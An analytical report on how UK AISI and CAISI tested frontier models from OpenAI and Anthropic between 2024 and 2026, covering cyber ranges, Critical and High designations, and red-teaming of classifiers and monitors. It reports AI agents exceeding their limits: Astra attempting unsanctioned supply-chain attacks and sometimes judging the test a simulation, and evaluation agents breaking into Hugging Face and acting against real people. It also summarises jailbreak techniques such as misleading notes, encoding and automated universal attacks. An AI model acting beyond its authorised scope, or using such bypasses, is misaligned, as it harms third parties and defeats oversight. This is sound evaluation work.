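The two institutes published cyber results for a named model as early as 2024, in their joint evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and NIST published the report on 19 November. Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period of access before the release. The tests covered biology, cyber capability, software and AI development, and safeguards, and compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The model answered questions in some tests and worked as an agent in others, using software tools until it finished a task or ran out of steps.

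The cyber results showed little progress. On the American institute's challenges, the upgraded Claude did slightly worse than the best comparison model. It solved 36% of UK AISI's challenges at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29% for the best comparison model. NIST cautioned that small differences might fall within the tests' margins of error. Gains were clearer in some areas outside cyber, such as the American institute's test of improving other machine-learning systems, where the upgraded Claude averaged 57% of the best human improvement, against 48% for the next-best model.

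The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model, so the findings could have affected that decision. The public report came out four weeks after customers began using the model, too late to affect the release. It served mainly as a baseline for later models, though NIST called the findings preliminary and said that more time and resources could have changed the conclusions.

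### UK AISI's simulated company network

By 2026 UK AISI had built much harder tests, including cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Getting from first reconnaissance to full control requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the range, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the network's office IT section, so the failure is little evidence of whether it can attack industrial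 equipment.

In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had finished it in 2 of 10 a few weeks earlier.

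| Model | When UK AISI reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | 2 of 10 | No completion reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. Two models with the same true success rate of 45% would still differ by three or more successes about one time in four. The newer Mythos checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was stronger, because no model had finished that range before.

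Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected users. UK AISI's first result probably came from the early version. If so, the score it published in April was for a weaker model than the one Anthropic had released.

UK AISI's scores could understate models' ability because the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap. Some scores could also be too high. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model may sometimes have passed without the skill being tested.

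The ranges also limit what these results show, because the model starts with access already gained, no defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. UK AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply

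Anthropic does not appear to have had a formal cyber threshold that these results could inform. Its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but did not define a level that would require stronger protections. The weapons thresholds Anthropic used for Mythos Preview in 2026 covered only chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic still limited the model to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. UK AISI published its results after Anthropic announced the model, though it may have shared them with the company earlier. The scores supported the case for restricting access, but they could not confirm a capability determination, because Anthropic's policy did not require one.

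OpenAI, by contrast, had already made GPT-5.5 generally available when UK AISI published its evaluation on 30 April (Willison, 2026). Yet the institute found the model similar in attack capability to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On expert-level tasks that test a single skill, such as reverse engineering, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Anthropic's users may have had a stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one UK AISI compared, which would explain part of the difference in access. The rest came from the companies' own judgments about safeguards and acceptable risk, which UK AISI's scores could not determine.

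### OpenAI's High designations in cyber

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets formal cyber thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, including by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in real attacks.

OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cyber in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). No model had finished The Last Ones by then, so the April and May results cannot have contributed to that designation. They may have come in time for GPT-5.5 or the GPT-5.6 models that followed.

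The best evidence on those later designations is a remark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about two tests that the company was retiring. OpenAI had used them to assess High capability in cyber. One was an internal set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and the other was a benchmark called CVE-Bench. Recent models had mastered both. The remark does not mention UK AISI's ranges. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also have seen the institute's results, but the company did not present them as part of the test for High.

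UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5 are compatible with a High designation but don't establish one, because a model slightly below High could get the same score. A model that sometimes takes over an undefended network has automated a whole operation, but not against the reasonably well-defended target in OpenAI's definition.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company based its conclusion on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the previous few days. It had rated its strongest earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

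A model reaches Critical in cyber if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a novel cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets.

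Before it had settled the question, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training. It also wrote that it "will work with relevant government agencies" and some AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. The future tense suggests that OpenAI took these precautions before any government test of those capabilities.

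On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. This was a stronger claim than its precautionary biological designations in 2025, which it made because it could not rule out High capability. OpenAI also declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The release began on 3 September, with access to the most advanced cyber capabilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

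OpenAI had been changing its protections for weeks by then. It had paused some training after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before the Critical announcement. A government finding that reached OpenAI in late August could have affected the final determination and the terms of release, but the company had begun its most disruptive precautions without one.

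### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material was in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

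The company therefore built a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

Two longer experiments came closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had source code, standard debugging tools and web access, and could run up to 64 subordinate agents.

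Astra produced a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. Astra defeated the public version after another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra found several unknown flaws and within 12 hours built an attack that gave an ordinary user account full control.

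Irregular, a private security company, ran outside tests of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. In a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six.

Irregular also reported that it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results fit OpenAI's conclusion less well. OpenAI's summary of its determination follows the first condition for Critical, which requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. The long experiments that OpenAI published covered one browser and one operating system.

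OpenAI may have regarded some of the products that Irregular broke into as hardened enough, and it withheld details of flaws that the products' makers had not yet fixed. It may also have treated Astra's performance on two very difficult targets as good evidence about many others. Both are reasonable ways to apply a broadly worded threshold, but another assessor could have accepted every published score and concluded that Astra was close to Critical but had not clearly reached it. A government test on several well-defended systems would have been especially useful here.

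### What the institutes had reported by 1 September

No public record shows that either institute had given OpenAI a finding on Astra's cyber capability by 1 September. OpenAI cited no government result in its announcement that day. In its account of cyber capability two days later, it named only one outside tester, Irregular.

UK AISI did test Astra before the release, but on other questions, namely whether the model would take actions nobody had asked for and how easily people could oversee it by reading its reasoning. OpenAI had the findings by 3 September, when it published summaries of both studies in the system card. It does not say when it received them, which may have been before the determination two days earlier.

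UK AISI found that OpenAI's interface often failed to return summaries of Astra's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyber tasks. It warned that this could weaken the kind of monitoring it "intends to use during cyber evaluations", which suggests that at least some of its cyber testing was still to come. It also ran out of time for some planned tests of how well people could monitor Astra as an agent.

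UK AISI had the expertise to measure cyber capability. In July, it and CAISI had published a joint cyber assessment of Kimi K3, a competing model. But UK AISI was also dealing with a security failure. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation, run with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October, the institute described recent security changes to its evaluations. The incident may have slowed its capability tests of Astra, though the published accounts do not establish this.

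CAISI's role is harder to assess because it already regularly tested OpenAI's models and could have given OpenAI a classified or confidential finding that the company could not disclose. On the published evidence, though, OpenAI reached its Critical determination through its own tests and Irregular's, and neither institute publicly confirmed or challenged it.

### Attacks that nobody requested

UK AISI published the post "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations" on 28 September. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people will install. OpenAI's system card had already reported the main finding, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* had already discussed it. The post's date is therefore weak evidence of when the finding could have influenced OpenAI.

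The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra went beyond its assigned target and tried to get malicious code into outside open-source projects. All of this was simulated, and Astra could not reach any real network or software project.

This finding concerns what the model does without being asked, whereas the Critical threshold concerns what it can do when someone wants it to attack. A model skilled enough to reach Critical could still never leave its assigned target, and a much weaker model could constantly attempt unauthorised attacks and fail at all of them.

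In the simulation, other language models generated the response to every command that Astra issued. If a response indicated that an attack had worked, this showed that Astra had attempted something plausible, but nobody had checked whether the attack would defeat a real, well-defended system. The results could not have shown whether Astra was Critical, even if OpenAI had received them weeks before its decision.

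They were relevant to the safeguards decision. OpenAI had identified two main ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm. A malicious user might direct it, or the model might take a harmful action on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

OpenAI's own test supported that claim. The company placed tempting but forbidden targets near some extremely hard challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. But UK AISI found that Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had included UK AISI's finding in its system card, but its summary did not compare Astra with earlier models on that test.

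The institute's result therefore cast doubt on part of OpenAI's case that the model behaves well, but it did not contradict the scores in OpenAI's own test, because Astra may avoid one kind of temptation and give in to another. Astra also often considered that the British test might be a simulation. The finding is much less worrying for real use if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation. But UK AISI noted that models from other companies had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting in them, and it was running further experiments on this question when OpenAI released Astra.

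### The effect of clearer instructions

OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra showed the unauthorised behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet use was allowed. When UK AISI prohibited it more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

The clearer prohibition cut the rate by a factor of 30. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, because the institute tested it on difficult challenges where earlier attempts had failed.

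### When agreement would count as confirmation

UK AISI and OpenAI both found that cyber capability was rising quickly in 2026. The length of the tasks that models could complete in UK AISI's tests was doubling every few months. UK AISI noted that its latest estimates were close to METR's, which implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Because separate groups found the same trend using different tasks, OpenAI's rising scores are less likely to have come from a flaw in its own tests.

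Fast progress across several independent tests is enough to support a precautionary designation, because a company that says it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold needs credible evidence that the model may be near it. The British results of April and May therefore gave OpenAI a good outside reason to be wary of its next model, whether or not anyone at the company used them that way.

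The claim that Astra had met the Critical threshold needed more specific evidence. If UK AISI had reported in August that Astra finished The Last Ones in all ten attempts, the result would have shown a large improvement, as OpenAI's tests did. It would not have confirmed that Astra could break into many hardened systems, because the network in The Last Ones has no active defences. In April the institute said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Tests on those ranges would be much closer to what the threshold describes.

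Agreement between a developer's and an institute's results is also weaker evidence when both rely on public material. In 2024, all of the American institute's cyber challenges and about a third of UK AISI's were public. Astra's use of a remembered flaw in ExploitBench shows how a model can score highly partly because of what it saw in training. If a company and an institute both test a model on published flaws, the model's memory of them can raise both scores. UK AISI's private challenges and OpenAI's set of recent flaws reduce this problem.

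OpenAI and UK AISI would also need to test the same version of the model with similar resources. A model with 64 helpers and more than a day to work may find an attack that it would miss under UK AISI's token cap. If UK AISI then reported that the model had failed, OpenAI could reasonably answer that the test had not shown the model's full ability. A success under the cap would be stronger evidence, because extra time and help would be unlikely to make the model less capable.

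On 22 September, OpenAI added its next releases, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra system card and designated both as High in cyber capability, one level below Astra's Critical designation. An institute could test where OpenAI set the boundary between the two levels by giving all three models the same well-defended targets. If GPT-6 Sol broke into nearly as many as Astra, OpenAI would have to explain why it designated only Astra as Critical.

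## Government tests of safeguards and the changes they led to

Once a developer treats a model as High or ASL-3, it can release the model only if it judges the safeguards adequate. Government testing has had its best documented effect on those safeguards. During 2025, UK AISI and CAISI repeatedly got past safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies changed them as a result. There is much less evidence that the tests affected whether or when the companies released their models.

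### What the safeguards had to achieve

Both companies expected that someone using a model to make a biological weapon would need its help many times over weeks or months. They therefore worried most about universal jailbreaks, which would let an attacker keep getting that help.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated monitors. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a reasoning model, which checked whether each answer was safe to show. Anthropic's equivalents, Constitutional Classifiers, are language models that scan Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material in real time.

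Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others could read it more strictly. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than about 10% to 20% of days.

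To disprove Anthropic's case, an institute would therefore have had to show that such jailbreaks were easy to find or slow to repair. Finding one would not have been enough. OpenAI made a similar allowance in its case for ChatGPT agent.

### Seven universal attacks before ChatGPT agent

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, two months before the launch of ChatGPT agent. The first tests used o3 with an earlier set of protections. Besides the access described earlier, the testers could read the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning it generates before its verdict. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts, so the testers could continue when an ordinary user might have been banned.

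Over four rounds, UK AISI attacked the prototypes and OpenAI repaired them. The institute found seven universal attacks that testers could later reproduce in early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI stated in the system card that it had patched all seven, but it had not yet shared the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, so no outside tester had confirmed by launch day that the patches worked.

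OpenAI supplied the biological queries for these tests. This kept the testers focused on material the company considered dangerous, but it may have hidden some weaknesses. Anthropic found in research on its own classifiers that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so an attack that failed on OpenAI's queries might have worked on other questions an attacker needed answered. This limitation doesn't affect the seven attacks the testers found.

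By September, UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers. It also began testing its monitors against a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks, so those attacks stayed useful after the first repair. Testing the model alone would have missed some of the flaws, which were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

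OpenAI says that it triaged all these reports, but it does not say that every one led to a repair, as it says the seven attacks did.

OpenAI also partly explained why UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the work, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have been noticed and eventually lost the account. The institute could still break the system, however, and the flags protect best against someone who develops the attack on OpenAI's own service. Someone who got a finished jailbreak from another person might set off far fewer. Anthropic considered that route in its own safeguards report and thought it unlikely, because the seller would have to keep the jailbreak away from anyone who might report it.

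CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent could access during a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The flaws were unrelated to whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

### The jailbreak still open when GPT-5 launched

OpenAI reused existing monitors for GPT-5 and did not repeat its own tests of them. UK AISI found several jailbreaks that bypassed GPT-5's refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting content, but one jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when the system card came out.

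Other testers did not get as far. FAR.AI, a private research organisation, spent 80 hours on the model and found one possible route past the monitoring, but the answers obtained that way were much worse. Participants on Gray Swan's public red-teaming platform made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of them and that the other two were grading errors.

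UK AISI therefore gave OpenAI something that the other testers had not, although UK AISI also had inside information that they apparently lacked. A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards but make its answers less useful. Anthropic had tested one expert's jailbreak in a trial in which 24 novices planned how to acquire a virus. Eight used the jailbreak on a protected Claude model, eight used an unprotected model, and eight had only the internet. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, and the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had made the model much less useful, and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same. The result gave OpenAI little reassurance, because UK AISI's jailbreaks had left GPT-5's abilities intact.

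OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nevertheless found the safeguards sufficient. In its published argument, OpenAI accepts the risk that someone will discover a "previously unknown" universal jailbreak after release, in almost the same words it used for ChatGPT agent. The argument omits the jailbreak that UK AISI had already found. OpenAI addressed that one separately, noting that anyone creating it would have triggered numerous flags and eventually a ban. This answer is reasonable if only UK AISI and OpenAI knew the method. Still, OpenAI did not treat a complete bypass, found by a government tester and not yet fixed, as a reason to delay release.

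### What the institutes found in Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They received models with protections ranging from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and refine it against stronger defences. They could also see the classifiers' scores, which showed how close an attempt had come to succeeding. The teams were in contact daily during critical phases.

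Anthropic lists five kinds of weakness that the testers exposed. The table sets them beside the findings at OpenAI.

| Finding | Company's response | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: seven universal attacks | Patched all seven | Before the ChatGPT agent launch |
| OpenAI: one jailbreak past every layer of GPT-5 | Was still patching it at launch | Before the GPT-5 launch |
| Anthropic: false notes that misled the classifiers | Patched | In early classifiers |
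| Anthropic: a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from detection | Restructured the safeguards | Undated |
| Anthropic: harmful requests disguised by encoding | Improved detection | Undated |
| Anthropic: universal jailbreaks tailored to its defences | Improved its filters | Undated |
| Anthropic: an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve safeguards | "Recently", as of September 2025 |

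Only one of these findings led to a redesign. Anthropic decided that patching the single exploit would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it changed the architecture to address the whole class of attacks. This was a large step by the standards of its May 2025 plan, in which Anthropic expected to make ordinary adjustments within one to ten days but allowed weeks to months for new defence techniques or architectural changes.

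The institutes also questioned the evidence behind Anthropic's safety case. They had access to its safeguards reports, and Anthropic credits them with testing its assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it should monitor a released model and how fast it could respond. They also helped identify parts of its threat models that might need more support. These comments could have had a more direct effect than any single jailbreak on Anthropic's judgment that its safeguards were sufficient, but Anthropic gives no example of a conclusion it changed in response.

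### Which tests came before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's documents from May 2025 do not credit either institute with testing the classifiers. The Opus 4 system card mentions the institutes only for their capability tests. The published safeguards report mentions recent tests of near-final systems by internal teams and unnamed "external partners".

Four months later, Anthropic wrote that both institutes had evaluated versions of the classifiers before deployment, on models "like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1". At least some of this testing very probably took place before Opus 4 launched on 22 May. Anthropic also says that the institutes found weaknesses before and after deployment, but it doesn't say which of the five findings came before.

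The misleading notes were described as working on early classifiers, which suggests a date before the launch. The automated system's success was described as recent in September, so it probably came after the launch of Opus 4 and perhaps after Opus 4.1 in August. The jailbreak that led to the redesign could date from before or after the Opus 4 launch. If the institutes found it during development, they helped determine the protections that Opus 4 launched with. If they found it afterwards, Anthropic had released the model with a weakness that it later considered serious enough to rebuild part of the system.

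In May, Anthropic also had evidence for its decision that did not come from the institutes. It had run a public challenge on an earlier set of classifiers, which guarded against chemical weapons questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. The production classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to defeat. But in automated tests on attacks from an earlier bug bounty, the near-final system blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack.

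### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Nearly all of these details come from the companies, which have an interest in publicizing problems they fixed because it makes them look open and their products look safer. They have less reason to publish findings that they disputed or could not fix. Neither company gives a full list of what the institutes reported, how severe each weakness was or how long each fix took.

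The institutes did little to fill these gaps in September 2025. The AI Security Institute published a short statement that referred readers to the two companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also referred readers to the posts, but added that the improvements came "as a result of" CAISI's research and evaluations, which confirms that the US government claimed credit for the same changes. The institutes also depend on voluntary access, which gives them a reason to avoid public criticism.

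The companies reported some unflattering results, which makes the rest of their accounts more credible. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that a jailbreak defeated every layer of GPT-5's protections, and Anthropic acknowledged a recent universal jailbreak without claiming to have fixed it.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. UK AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The 40-fold difference supports the companies' claim that safeguards can improve quickly, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from UK AISI's findings and how much from the developers' own work.

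### Why the institutes could change safeguards more easily than determinations

A tester who finds a jailbreak can give the developer a working attack. The developer's engineers can run it, see the harmful answer and start on a fix without first agreeing on what a novice could do with that answer, whereas a capability score still needs interpreting.

Repairing safeguards can also be quick. Anthropic estimated that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deploying it might take days. Raising a model's capability level, by contrast, can require a new set of protections. Once a developer has assigned a model a higher level as a precaution, another alarming capability result would usually change little, but a new vulnerability in the safeguards would still need fixing.

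The safeguard tests therefore challenged the protections. The institutes used their own methods, and their findings came early enough for at least some weaknesses to be fixed and led to visible changes. The tests did not directly affect the capability determinations, but they may have done so indirectly. UK AISI helped strengthen OpenAI's monitors, and reusing those monitors made it easier for OpenAI to treat GPT-5 as High.

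The institutes had less influence on the decision about whether safeguards were sufficient. Testers can prove that a safeguard fails, but if they don't manage to break it, they may only have run out of time. The companies' leaders still had to decide how many failures, and of what kind, were acceptable in a released product.

### Whether any finding held up a release

Neither company reports, in its account of the 2025 work, that a government test led it to postpone a launch or reverse a finding that its safeguards were sufficient. As far as the record shows, the companies made the repairs as part of launches they had already planned, or after those launches.

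This is partly a sign that the arrangement worked. UK AISI started testing OpenAI's prototypes in May, which left time for four rounds of fixes before July. If it had first seen the system a week before launch, the same seven attacks might have forced a delay. OpenAI could also have moved an internal date by a few days without telling anyone. GPT-5 is more revealing because OpenAI released it knowing about a bypass that had not been fixed.

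According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing and that OpenAI mitigated the reported attacks before release.

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, using legal powers that neither institute has. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the controls as the first government intervention to lead to the suspension of general access to a model.

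Anthropic said at the time that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The method involved asking the model to find and fix flaws in a particular piece of software, which Anthropic argued other models could already do. If that description is accurate, the weakness was much narrower than the one UK AISI had found in GPT-5, which OpenAI released on schedule while working on the patch.

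## Anthropic's 2026 biological and chemical decisions, with and without UK testing

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic briefly suspended because of the US export controls, are two versions of the same model. Fable 5 is public and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is for vetted users and lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026, with a system card that included UK AISI's findings on several subjects. In September, Anthropic released their successors, reportedly without letting UK AISI test them first. The two releases offer the closest available comparison between a decision about biological risk made with UK testing and one made without it.

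### CB-1 and CB-2

CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Like the CBRN-3 threshold of 2025, it concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, but it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons.

CB-2 covers novel weapons. At present, a well-resourced team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists to develop such a weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it in place of that specialist, from designing the agent to releasing it.

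A model could make a team of experts much faster and more likely to succeed, yet stay below CB-2 because the team still needed its rarest expert. The ASL-4 weapons threshold of 2025 was easier to reach, since it required only substantial help to a state programme.

### The June judgment on Mythos 5

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as if it had passed the CB-1 threshold, although it was not fully confident that it had. On novel weapons, Anthropic wrote in the June system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the CB-2 threshold.

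The two statements are compatible under the definition of CB-2. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success, but could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. It conceded that the model might already be able to replace such expertise in a few areas. Under the 2025 wording, the help Anthropic described would have come close to putting the model over the threshold.

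The strongest single sign of CB-2 capability came from a peaceful exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

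Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The scores are consistent with this, since generalists would take the top two places one time in five if all six teams were equally good. But Anthropic describes no teams that worked without the model, so the exercise can't show whether the specialists would have had an advantage on this task without it.

Anthropic also cited a test in which models predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. Earlier models did worse when given misleading training data, but Mythos 5 did not. Several experts who questioned the model said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

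The case against CB-2 relied mostly on how Mythos 5 failed. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to extend whatever plan a user proposed, sometimes carrying out steps it had already identified as flawed, and it missed how errors add up over a long project. In one trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also had no laboratory evidence on whether the model's designs would work, and it expected the model to perform worse in real research than in tests.

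Biologists could reasonably disagree about how much these failures matter. A gap that would stop a novice might be routine to fill for a team that already has several experts, which is the kind of team CB-2 concerns. Anthropic published no score that would settle how original a model must be to replace a leading specialist.

### No government view on CB-2

Anthropic credits several private organisations in the chemical and biological section of the June card, including Deloitte, SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics, which provided two tests of biological design. It names no government assessor there. The "CAIS" credited for a virology test is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, not CAISI.

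UK AISI's work appears elsewhere in the card, under cyber capability, cyber safeguards, alignment and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. In the cyber tests, an early version of Mythos 5 took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, matching the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. On a harder network with basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, but no model completed all 23 steps.

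These results could inform a cyber decision because by June Anthropic was using two cyber tiers from its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier. The results could not show whether the model could replace a leading weapons biologist.

UK AISI had early access to the model, but any view it formed on CB-2 is not public. The institute may not have tested the model's biological capabilities, or it may have given Anthropic a private opinion either way. On automated AI research, Anthropic reported that METR's testing was consistent with its own conclusion. It reported no such agreement from a government body on biology, which suggests that it had no endorsement it was free to publish. Anthropic says that external evaluators' input contributes to its risk determinations, but does not say which input affected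 which determination.

Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing these attempts. A government could have helped with that second judgment, since intelligence agencies are much better placed than a company to make it, but Anthropic cites no government source for it.

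If a government tester had concluded that Fable 5 could replace a world-leading specialist, the greatest effect might have been on security. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security against theft, which would have been harder to justify after such a finding. Declaring the model CB-2 might have changed little for the public, because Anthropic had already added classifiers that block frontier biology research and pass those requests to a weaker model.

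### The determinations from July to November

Anthropic's later decisions relied heavily on the June judgment. It treated each of the models in the table as CB-1 but not CB-2.

| Release in 2026 | Anthropic's comparison with earlier models | Biological safeguards on the public version | UK AISI's known role before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Significant gains over Mythos Preview | Expanded | Cyber, safeguards, alignment and monitoring |
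| Opus 5, July | No more capable overall than Fable 5 | Narrower than Fable 5's | Unclear |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | Same as Fable 5's | Reportedly no access to Mythos 5.1 |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 | Same as Fable 5's | Unclear |

Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from late June, was an easier case. Anthropic judged that it gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological or chemical weapons.

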